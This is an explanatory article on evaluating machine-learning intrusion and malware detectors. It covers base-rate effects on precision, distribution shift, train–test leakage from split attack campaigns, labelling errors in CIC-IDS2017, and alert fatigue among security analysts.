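# Evaluating deployed classifiers under data drift and real operating conditions

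## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment changes

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on malware detectors that catch about 95 percent of malicious programs in the laboratory. On recordings from users' own computers, they caught about 17 percent at the same false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Both figures are sound, but they measure performance on different data.

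A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes after training on labelled examples. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and security companies use them to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed, labelled datasets with a scoring rule. Once deployed, a classifier works in an operational environment made up of the network, machines, users, attackers and other defences around it. Inputs there differ from the benchmark's inputs, which is called distribution shift. They also keep changing, and distribution shift that arises over time is called data drift.

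Computer security has an unusually wide gap between benchmark scores and results in deployment. Intrusion detectors flag malicious activity, usually in network traffic, and their published scores are close to perfect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists several papers with accuracy above 99 percent on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of recorded traffic, and one with 100 percent on a similar set, UNSW-NB15. Yet organisations often discover real intrusions only weeks or months after they begin.

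### From an input to an alert

Most intrusion detectors work on flows. A flow is a record that summarizes one network conversation, with values such as its duration, packet count and byte count. The classifier *f* turns the record *x* into a score *f(x)*, often an estimated probability that the flow is malicious, and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold τ. The malware detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested work the same way, but their input is the sequence of actions a program performs while it runs, such as opening files and starting processes. One part of the model converts that sequence into a list of numbers, and another converts those numbers into a score.

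The threshold is a choice. Raising it removes false alarms but also loses some true detections, so the same trained model can give very different results at two thresholds.

Suppose a detector processes a test set of 1,000 flows, 200 of them malicious. A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes by true class and by decision:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
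| Benign | 8 false positives | 792 true negatives | 800 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of malicious inputs that raise an alert: 180/200 = 90 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alert: 8/800 = 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 180/188 = 95.7 percent.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 92.8 percent.

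Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.2 percent. It is a poor guide when one class dominates, because a detector that never raised an alert would have 80 percent accuracy on this test set, and more on one with fewer attacks.

The true-positive and false-positive rates each use a single row of the table, so changing the proportion of malicious to benign flows does not change them. Precision and F1 combine the rows, so they depend on that proportion. The 95.7 percent above applies when one flow in five is malicious, and precision falls as attacks become rarer.

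AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from the scores themselves rather than the counts. It is the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. If two malicious flows score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign flows score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four malicious–benign pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. It is also the area under the curve of true-positive rate plotted against false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Most of that area lies at false-positive rates that no operator of a busy network would accept, so two detectors with equal AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold someone actually uses. Campos prefers precision, recall, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, arguing that they are more informative than accuracy or AUROC when attacks are a small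 minority.

### What a held-out test estimates

Developers normally train a classifier on one part of a benchmark and score it on the rest. Write *P* for the distribution that produced the benchmark, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the expected loss:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

The held-out test estimates R(f; P) by averaging the loss over *n* test examples. If those examples are independent draws from *P*, the distribution that supplied the training data, the average converges to R(f; P) as *n* grows. Statisticians call this condition the independent-and-identically-distributed assumption. In the table above, the error rate is 2.8 percent, with a standard error of √(0.028 × 0.972 / 1000), or about half a percentage point. A test set a hundred times larger would reduce the standard error to about a twentieth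 of a point.

The operator cares about R(f; Q), the loss on the distribution *Q* of data in service. R(f; P) and R(f; Q) are certain to be equal only if *Q* is the same as *P*, though they may be equal by chance otherwise. A larger test set makes the estimate of R(f; P) more precise but does not change the difference between R(f; P) and R(f; Q), so a score reported to two decimal places can still be a very poor estimate of performance in deployment.

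The independence half of the assumption can fail even inside the benchmark. As Campos points out, one attack campaign produces many closely related flows. Examples include Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping connections open with very slow requests, and repeated password guessing against the remote-login service SSH. Splitting the flows at random puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well by recognising a campaign it has trained on. The standard error is also misleading, because ten thousand flows from one password-guessing run are much closer to one observation of an attack than to ten thousand. Campos's remedy is to treat the whole campaign as the unit and test only on campaigns absent from training. This gives a more reliable estimate of performance on new attacks in the benchmark's own network, but performance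 under *Q* may still differ.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Each kind of distribution shift is a change in one of these factors.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the arrival in 2016 of QUIC, a protocol that carries encrypted web traffic, as the most recent milestone in the changing make-up of internet traffic. A company whose browsers switch to QUIC produces flows with unfamiliar timing and packet sizes, but the switch does not make harmless traffic malicious. In principle, an evaluator can correct for covariate shift without new labels by weighting each benchmark example by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs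 common in service count for more. But weighting cannot show how the classifier handles QUIC flows if the benchmark contains none.

**Label shift** is a change in the base rate, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. UNSW-NB15 has roughly seven benign flows for every attack, whereas attacks on a working network may be thousands of times rarer. Under pure label shift, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, and an operator who knows the new base rate can use them to calculate the new precision. This works only if the mix of attacks also stays the same. If the benchmark's attacks are mostly traffic floods and the network's attackers mostly guess passwords, P(x | y) has changed too.

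**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct label for the same input changes. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a manager at a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation for attacks. A language model there kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as suspected data theft, but they were scheduled backups. On a network with no night-time backups, the same pattern might well deserve an alert. What counts as concept shift depends partly on which features the classifier receives. If the input had included the backup schedule and the backup server's address, the two situations would have been different inputs, each with a stable label. Without such features, correcting the classifier requires labelled examples from the new setting.

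Deployed classifiers seldom face only one kind of drift, and the kinds are mathematically linked. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), so when the base rate P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not, the probability that a given flow is malicious still changes. A score that corresponded to a 70 percent chance of an attack on the benchmark corresponds to a much lower chance where attacks are rare, even if the classifier ranks flows as well as ever.

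Shift also has two sources, which the single letter *Q* does not distinguish. Data differ between places, so a detector trained on one network may fail on its first day in another. Data also drift over time in any one place. It helps to index *Q* by environment and date, with the benchmark fixed at one value of each. Kaya and colleagues collected their laboratory recordings from the same period as their recordings from users' computers, so drift can explain little of the fall in their results. The place of recording and the selection of programs did change. Differences between places call for local data before launch, while drift calls for retraining afterwards. In their 2024 discussion paper *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, Husák, Manoj and Kumar knew of no long-term measurements that an operator could use to decide whether to retrain monthly or yearly.

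Strictly speaking, concept drift is concept shift that arises over time, but security researchers often use the term for any decay in performance over time, whichever factor has changed.

### What the formula leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of R(f; Q) would treat the classifier as if it worked alone on a fixed stream of inputs. Anti-malware products run their checks in sequence. Blocklists and signatures, which match known malware, come first, followed by models that examine a file without running it and then, in the scheme that Kaya and colleagues describe, a classifier that monitors what the program does as it runs. This last classifier receives only the programs that the earlier stages left undecided, which tend to be harder to classify than the average program in a public collection. Its *Q* also changes whenever the vendor adds a signature, even if attackers do nothing different.

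Attackers react, so *Q* depends on *f*. Many malware authors make their programs check for a sandbox (a controlled machine in which analysts run and record suspicious programs) and suppress the malicious behaviour if they find one. Other attackers learn how to stay below the alerting threshold, and Crowley (2026) warns in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that a security team relying on alerts alone is exposed to them. In that survey, 86 percent of respondents said that endpoint alerts (alerts from security software on users' computers) trigger a response from their team, against 63 percent for evidence from proactive searches. The attacks in a benchmark predate a new detector, so it can catch all of them and still help its owner little if live attackers abandon the technique it recognises.

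A benchmark comes with correct labels, but in deployment labels arrive late and unevenly. The accepted label of a new program can take days to years to settle. Analysts learn which alerts were false by investigating them, but a missed intrusion raises no alert to investigate. The malicious programs in Kaya and colleagues' data had all got past the vendor's defences when they first ran, so an operator who calculated recall that week from known cases would have left them out.

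Finally, errors have unequal costs. With base rate π, a cost *m* for each missed attack and a cost *a* for each false alarm, the expected cost of errors per input is

π × (1 − true-positive rate) × m + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × a

and the best threshold depends on all of these. The value of *a* depends heavily on what follows an alert. Where a system blocks traffic automatically, Husák and colleagues observe, operators often set thresholds to bring false positives to zero whatever that does to detection, since a mistaken block can harm the organisation itself. Practitioners disagree even about a single action. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that locking an account by mistake is no great matter, because an administrator can unlock it the next day; another thought automated responses too risky.

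Counting by flow further misrepresents the consequences of errors. One network scan can span hundreds or thousands of flows, so a detector that labels every flow correctly may overwhelm an analyst with alerts about a single event. Another that misses most of those flows may still reveal the scan in time. Flow-level recall would rank the first detector higher, even though the second would be more useful for many purposes.

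### The gap between research and adoption

*Outside the Closed World*, by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), is the classic account of this gap. It deals mainly with anomaly detection, in which a system learns a profile of normal traffic and flags departures from it. Researchers had studied this approach extensively, but operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. Learning algorithms are good at finding activity similar to their examples, but an anomaly detector has to find activity it has no examples of. It can do so only if its profile of normal activity is complete, which is the closed world of the title.

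They added several difficulties particular to the field. A poor product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a miss may mean a breach. Good training data are scarce. Traffic varies so much, even within one network, that "normal" is hard to define. After an alert about unusual activity, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack or new software. The shortage of realistic public data also makes sound evaluation difficult.

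Dietz and colleagues reviewed 166 papers on machine learning for network intrusion detection published from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 57 percent gave no false-positive rate, and another 30 percent reported a rate above 1 percent, which the reviewers considered too high for production. They judged that the models in 64 percent of the papers might not generalise, often because the papers used a single dataset or simulated data. The reviewers admit that the 1 percent limit is arbitrary, and they cite interviews in which not all practitioners considered false alerts a major problem. They also assume that adoption is low and suggest possible reasons for it, but do not measure it.

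Husák and colleagues searched GitHub for working software and found mostly scripts for training and testing models on datasets. Very few could process live traffic. They single out one exception, Slips, a research prototype from the Czech Technical University that combines several models with threat-intelligence feeds and raises an alert only once enough evidence has built up. A search of public code reveals little about commercial products, though. They name several vendors that advertise machine learning, mostly for anomaly detection, and note that it is hard to learn what methods these vendors use.

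Surveys of security staff seem at first to contradict all this. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), Boughton and Reid reported that 68 percent of 58 professionals worked for organisations that used at least one AI-driven security tool, most commonly to detect and sort threats. Only 19 percent expressed a high degree of trust in the tools' recommendations. Crowley's survey of 444 respondents found that 79 percent used AI or machine-learning tools, 36 percent as part of a defined workflow and 43 percent outside one. The most common approach, at 38 percent, was to use a vendor's product without customising it.

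These figures count any AI tool, including general assistants that help analysts write reports, so neither survey shows how many organisations rely on a trained classifier to detect intrusions. The smaller survey also recruited largely through LinkedIn. Machine learning is no longer rare in security teams, but it is much less clear whether they commonly use the kind of detector most often studied in research. The earlier interview studies that Thurner and colleagues cite found low adoption. Practitioners in those studies blamed unreliable alarms and models that nobody could test adequately for a high-security environment.

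## Why rare attacks turn small error rates into mostly false alarms

On a working network, where nearly all traffic is harmless, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms, even if it finds almost every attack. The same rate looks excellent on most test sets.

### From error rates to precision

If a network carries 10 million flows a day and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, it carries 1,000 malicious flows and 9,999,000 benign ones. A detector with a true-positive rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent raises 990 correct alerts and 99,990 false ones. Its precision is 990/100,980, or about 1 percent. On a balanced test set, with as many malicious flows as benign ones, the same detector has a precision of 99 percent.

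Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With base rate π, true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, the probability that a flow is malicious, given that it raised an alert, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all flows that are malicious and raise an alert. The denominator adds the benign flows that raise one. The same relation is easier to read as odds:

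precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR/FPR, which is 99 here. On the balanced test set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 99 to 1, but on the network they start at 1 to 9,999 and rise only to 1 to 101.

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate has to equal TPR × π / (1 − π), which is 0.0099 percent, or about one benign flow in 10,000. Better detection hardly helps, because a true-positive rate of 100 percent would still leave precision at about 1 percent. With the true-positive rate held at 99 percent, the daily figures are:

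| False-positive rate | False alerts | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 100,980 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 10,989 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,990 | 49.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1,090 | 90.8% |

Holding the detection rate constant is optimistic, since raising the threshold normally reduces detections as well as false alarms. The workload also becomes heavy long before precision looks bad. At five minutes per alert, an analyst gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so 1,990 alerts would occupy about 21 analysts, and 100,980 would occupy more than a thousand.

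Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that has the same figures as the detector above. The test is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

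Axelsson then imagines a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. Several detectors with published results had rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, and the required false-positive rate is proportional to that number.

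Security writers use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. Axelsson means the share of benign events that raise an alarm. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, uses the term for the share of alarms that are false, and states that this is often above 95 percent for intrusion detectors. The detector in the example has a false alarm rate of 1 percent in Axelsson's sense and 99 percent in the *Cry Wolf* sense.

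Test sets for both malware and network traffic therefore need a realistic share of attacks, unless the evaluator recalculates precision for a realistic base rate. In *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang recalculated precision for attacks that guess which web page someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had often tested on similar numbers of sensitive and ordinary pages, which implies that about half of all visits are to sensitive pages. With 1,000 ordinary visits for each sensitive one, the best earlier attack had a precision of 0.14.

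### Setting the threshold

To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, a developer runs the detector on calibration data, which are benign flows it did not train on, and sets the alert threshold at the 99.99th percentile of their scores. With a million flows, that is the 100th-highest score. The procedure needs no examples of attacks. If new benign flows come from the same distribution, about 0.01 percent of them will raise alerts, with a typical sampling error of about a tenth of that rate.

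Small calibration sets are much less reliable. With 10,000 flows, the threshold would depend on the single highest score. Checking a very low false positive rate afterwards takes just as much data. Wang describes a case with 80,000 ordinary pages and four false positives, which gives a precision of 0.9 at a ratio of 1,000 to 1. With only four false positives, the data support only a claim that precision is at least 0.76.

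Live traffic is plentiful, but nobody can be sure it is all benign. In the example network, a million unfiltered flows would contain about 100 malicious ones, the same as the number of alerts the developer intends to allow. Some of them would rank among the top 100 scores and push the threshold higher than intended, so the detector would miss more attacks.

The larger problem is that benign traffic in service may differ from the calibration data. Suppose a company installs backup software that produces 1 percent of its benign flows, and 5 percent of those flows score above the threshold. The overall false-positive rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 percent. That adds about 5,000 false alerts a day and cuts precision from about one-half to 14 percent, although 99 percent of the benign traffic is unchanged. Accuracy falls by only about 0.05 percentage points. A very low false-positive rate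 depends on the most unusual benign flows, so a small new group of them can raise it sharply. Researchers have measured similar failures in filters that screen the inputs of language models.

An evaluation that introduces new attacks but keeps the same background traffic will not reveal this. Axelsson suspected that a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had this weakness. The systems' detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but their false-alarm rates did not rise to match.

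Operators can also set a threshold from costs if they treat the score as a probability. If a missed attack costs *m* and a false alarm costs *a*, an alert is worth raising when the probability of an attack exceeds a/(a + m). This requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of flows scored 0.8 are attacks. Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for three kinds of classifier on the NSL-KDD benchmark. The gap was at most 0.007 on held-out training data and between 0.170 and 0.209 on the official test file, which contains new types of attack. On UNSW-NB15, whose test file has the same attack categories as its training file, the gap stayed between 0.025 and 0.068.

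Refitting the scores on more data like the training set did not reliably help. Refitting them on about a hundred labelled records from the new data produced most of the improvement. This is harder on a live network, because a random sample of a hundred flows from the example network would contain no attacks 99% of the time.

### Measures for the low end of the scale

False-positive rates below 0.01 percent can contribute at most 0.0001 to AUROC. A detector that scores 1 percent of benign flows above every attack and the other 99 percent below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. On the example network, however, it would rank 99,990 benign flows above the first malicious one, and its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would be zero. A second detector that ranks half the attacks above every benign flow and scores the rest no better than chance has an AUROC of only 0.75, but it would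 find 500 of the 1,000 malicious flows before its first false alert.

AUROC is still useful when the threshold is unknown. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, chose it to compare ways of ranking alerts because security teams differ in how many they can review. For teams that can review only a small fraction, they advise average precision, which penalises false alerts near the top of the list much more heavily than AUROC does. An operator deciding whether to install a detector needs to know its recall at a stated false-positive rate that the team could tolerate. So Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of the published curves at 5 percent for the weaker detectors and at 0.01 percent for the stronger ones.

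Evaluators also need to report recall separately for each type of attack. If 990 of the day's 1,000 malicious flows belong to network scans and ten to data theft, a detector can miss all ten theft flows and still have 99 percent recall.

Evaluators should report the false-positive rate together with the number of false alerts it would produce per day at the operator's own traffic volume. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) adds the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, as a measure of whether the team can keep up.

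### What analysts face

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the team received about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking handled 45 percent of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

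Only 0.01 percent of the alerts came from successful attacks. Another 27 percent came from failed attempts, and 49 percent came from benign triggers, events that correctly match a detection rule but have a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own vulnerability scans. The researchers could not confidently explain the rest. The system's precision is therefore at least 27 percent if failed attempts count as attacks, and close to zero if only successful ones do.

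Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99 percent of the team's alarms were false and said the team still had to look at them. The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture listed as a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off the alarm for database attacks, and the analysts could not turn off the rule.

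This helps explain why security staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not regard false positives as a major problem, a finding that seemed to contradict the complaints. Analysts may not call an alert a false positive if the tool applied its rule correctly, even if the alert wasted their time. A more accurate classifier would not necessarily spare them that work unless it also had information about the organisation's scans, old software and product names. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, and the Illinois alerts came from rules, so both studies are better evidence about the burden of alerts in general than about learned detectors.

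Ignoring an alarm can have serious consequences. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new malware detector raised an alarm before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Analysts in Bangalore passed it on to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Axelsson had guessed, from research on power stations and other industrial plants, that operators would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. Security teams evidently keep using systems with much lower precision, but they may not examine each alert well.

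Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European security centre six cases built from its own alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83 percent of their answers, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the cause. An analyst who closes a false alarm without knowing what triggered it will have difficulty preventing the next one. The other 17 percent of judgements were wrong, so human review does not catch every classifier error.

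### Grouping alerts and checking them twice

A higher false-positive rate might be tolerable if software grouped related alerts, or if a second check removed most of the false ones before an analyst saw them. In the Illinois data, 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks in the later period came from a single break-in, after which the intruder used the captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords. An average machine had 0.14 alerts in four hours, so grouping alerts by machine would have made the captured server stand out. The other two attacks in that period produced only 12 alerts and 1 alert.

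Uetz and colleagues tested a more elaborate version called risk-based alerting, which raises an alert's priority if, for example, several different rules fire on the same machine within an hour. In the dataset with the rarest true alerts, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 true alerts, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity alone. In another dataset, the top tenth contained 50 of 51, compared with about eight.

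The top tenth of the first dataset still contains about 920 alerts, and fewer than 5 percent of them are true. On the example network, a perfect ranking would put all 990 correct alerts in the top tenth, along with more than 9,000 false ones. Seven of the eight datasets came from testbeds with simulated users. The best scores used alerts from both before and after the event, which delays a decision by about half an hour. With only the earlier alerts, mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. An attacker who knows the scheme can also spread the steps of an attack over time.

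Grouping alerts can also omit useful details. The monitoring software in Illinois combined scanning alerts into summaries that left out the machines scanned, and Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52 percent of alerts before searching the connection logs. Grouping also cannot reveal an attack that raises no alert. Users or other tools found four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 without help from the network alerts.

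A second check lowers the false-positive rate because the rates of the two stages multiply. If the first stage flags 1 percent of benign flows and the second passes on 1 percent of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.01 percent, which is what the example network needs for half its alerts to be correct. But the second rate has to hold for the benign flows that the first stage wrongly flagged, which is more likely if the second stage uses new information, such as a list of scheduled backups. True-positive rates also multiply, so every attack that the second stage rejects is an additional miss.

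Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested a second stage in which language models could search logs before closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. On 1,247 alerts from a recorded testbed attack, five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. The models often closed an alert because a search had returned nothing, and asking a model to review its own decision introduced more errors than it corrected. In a later version, one agent proposed a decision, another challenged it and a third judged the dispute, with stronger evidence required to close an alert. This version missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

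The test was easier than it appears from those figures. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed all others would have missed only 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The sample contained just two alerts for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights, so the overall miss rate is weak evidence of how often attacks at that stage would be missed.

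Attacks also made up 18 percent of the sample. The published figures imply that the system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, the 14,000 alerts left each day in Illinois would shrink to roughly 160, which nine people could plausibly investigate. Nearly all of those alerts would still be false alarms, because successful attacks raised alerts there on only 3 of 578 days.

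## How classifiers score well on flawed benchmark data

Each connection from a password-guessing tool carries the same greeting, a few guesses and a refusal, so one campaign adds many near-identical flows to a dataset. CIC-IDS2017 contains 13,832 such flows from only two campaigns, which used a tool called Patator against two login services.

### The same attack in training and test

If one of these campaigns produced 7,000 flows, a random 70/30 split would put about 4,900 of them in the training set and 2,100 in the test set. Even a campaign of 11 flows would almost certainly have some in the training set, since the probability that all of them land in the test set is 0.3¹¹, or about 2 in a million. This overlap is a form of leakage, meaning that training includes information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. Here, that information is labelled flows from the same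 attack, which an operator would not have when the attack has just begun.

Some flows are exact copies of others. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started with 2.1 million flows from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and left out addresses, ports and timestamps. It then discarded the 18 percent of flows that were exact duplicates or were identical but had different labels. Removing these flows helps but does not stop the leakage, because two flows that differ by a millisecond both remain in the data.

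The effect of random splitting on the score depends on the metric. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared random splits with splits that kept each traffic recording whole. With all features, random splitting raised attack recall from 80.6 to 93.5 percent, but macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) barely changed, going from 88.4 to 88.0 percent. With only traffic behaviour features, random splitting lowered precision from 86.8 to 73.4 percent. This is plausibly because most attack recordings also contain harmless traffic, so a model that recognises the recording flags some of its harmless flows too.

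Developers can also introduce leakage when they prepare the data. If a developer fills in missing values with the median of the whole dataset, the test flows influence the training flows. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calculates its medians from the training portion alone, but acknowledges that its random cross-validation still puts flows from the same campaign in both the training and test sets.

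### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos tested how much scores fall when no campaign appears in both the training and test data. The study used UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and its 16-million-flow successor, CIC-IDS2018. Campos first shuffled and split the flows, as is usual. On CIC-IDS2017, a decision tree and a random forest (many decision trees that vote) both reached an F1 score of 0.997 at separating attacks from benign traffic.

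Campos then left out each campaign in turn, training models on the others and testing them on the one left out. Where a dataset did not identify its campaigns, Campos approximated them by day. The models were random forests and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. The best F1 score on CIC-IDS2017 fell to 0.596, with more than half of the attack flows missed.

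| Training and test data | Best F1, attack or benign | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | 0.596 | 0.801 | 0.474 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.912 |
| CIC-IDS2018, campaigns held out | 0.767 | 0.870 | 0.686 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | 0.776 | 0.897 | 0.683 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | 0.459 | 0.538 | 0.401 |

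The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 does not isolate the effect of leakage. The random-split models used default settings and unbalanced data, whereas the later models trained on a reduced share of benign flows and had a maximum tree depth of 10 or less. The held-out test also did more than remove near-copies. Campos merged five denial-of-service tools into one class and treated each tool as a campaign, so the model had to recognise a tool it had never trained on, which is a fair requirement for a detector.

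Port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine to find out which services it runs, are an extreme case. Campos merged these scans with "infiltration", a class with only 36 flows in the original dataset. The merged class has 158,840 flows from two campaigns, so holding out the scan leaves only 36 examples of the class for training. Unsurprisingly, the model trained to name the type of attack identified none of the class correctly. Port scans make up about 29 percent of all attack flows in the dataset, so this one campaign can greatly affect overall recall.

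Holding out campaigns from UNSW-NB15 did little harm to the simplest task, separating attacks from benign traffic. A random forest did this with a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) of 99.3 percent. Campos divided the dataset into four blocks that each contain all nine attack categories, so the training data always included attacks of the same categories as the held-out ones. When the model had to name the category, its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2 percent, and it labelled many denial-of-service flows as "exploits".

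In the transfer tests between the 2017 and 2018 datasets, scores dropped sharply compared with random splits, as Campos reports, but not always compared with splits that held out campaigns. The random forest trained on 2017 data scored 0.776 on 2018 data, slightly above the best model trained on 2018 data with campaigns held out. Moving from the 2017 network to the 2018 one therefore seems to have lowered the score little beyond the drop caused by new campaigns. XGBoost trained on 2017 data had a precision of 0.996 on 2018 data but found less than a quarter of the attacks. The best model trained on 2018 data scored only 0.459 on 2017 data. Both datasets came from the same institute, which used largely the same attack tools, and Campos used the uncorrected versions of both for this test.

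### Errors in the flows and labels

The best score on the corrected data was 0.949, so the models were not the only problem. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CIC-IDS2017 by recording five days of traffic in a test network with simulated users. It then converted the packets into flows with its own program, CICFlowMeter. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked the program's source code and the original recordings and found errors at almost every stage.

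The most widespread error is in how CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, a normal connection ends once both sides have sent a closing signal, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first signal. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows make up 25.9 percent of the dataset and half of some attack categories. The program also sometimes swapped the source and destination of the next flow. Because the labels depended on which machine had contacted the other, an attack flow could be labeled benign.

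The institute labelled all traffic between an attacker and a victim during a set period as an attack, without checking its content. Many of the connections labelled as web attacks carried no data from the attacker. The dataset has 652 flows labelled as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. Campos's corrected version, which includes only successful attacks, has 18 such flows.

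The Hulk denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 did not work. Hulk is supposed to tie up a web server by keeping connections open, but the version used for the dataset sent requests to close them. It accounts for about 230,000 flows, or roughly 40% of all attack flows in the dataset.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 percent of the traffic records in the 2017 dataset. Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the review to the 2018 dataset in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). Campos took the corrected 2017 data from their work.

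Random splits help hide errors like these. If thousands of leftover flows are labeled "attack", most of them go into training, and a classifier that matches the flows in the test set to their near-copies is marked correct for repeating the label. When a whole campaign is missing from training, the classifier has to rely on what different attacks have in common, and two closing packets contain very little information about that. This probably explains why the same bad data produced a score of 0.997 in one test and 0.596 in the other.

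Some of the improvement on the corrected data may have other causes. Removing the failed attacks also removed flows that were hard to tell from harmless ones. The corrected version has three infiltration campaigns instead of two, and about 72,000 more flows in that class, so the model may have trained on flows more similar to the held-out port scan. The model still had difficulty with cross-site scripting and SQL injection, but those classes are now too small to affect the overall F1 score.

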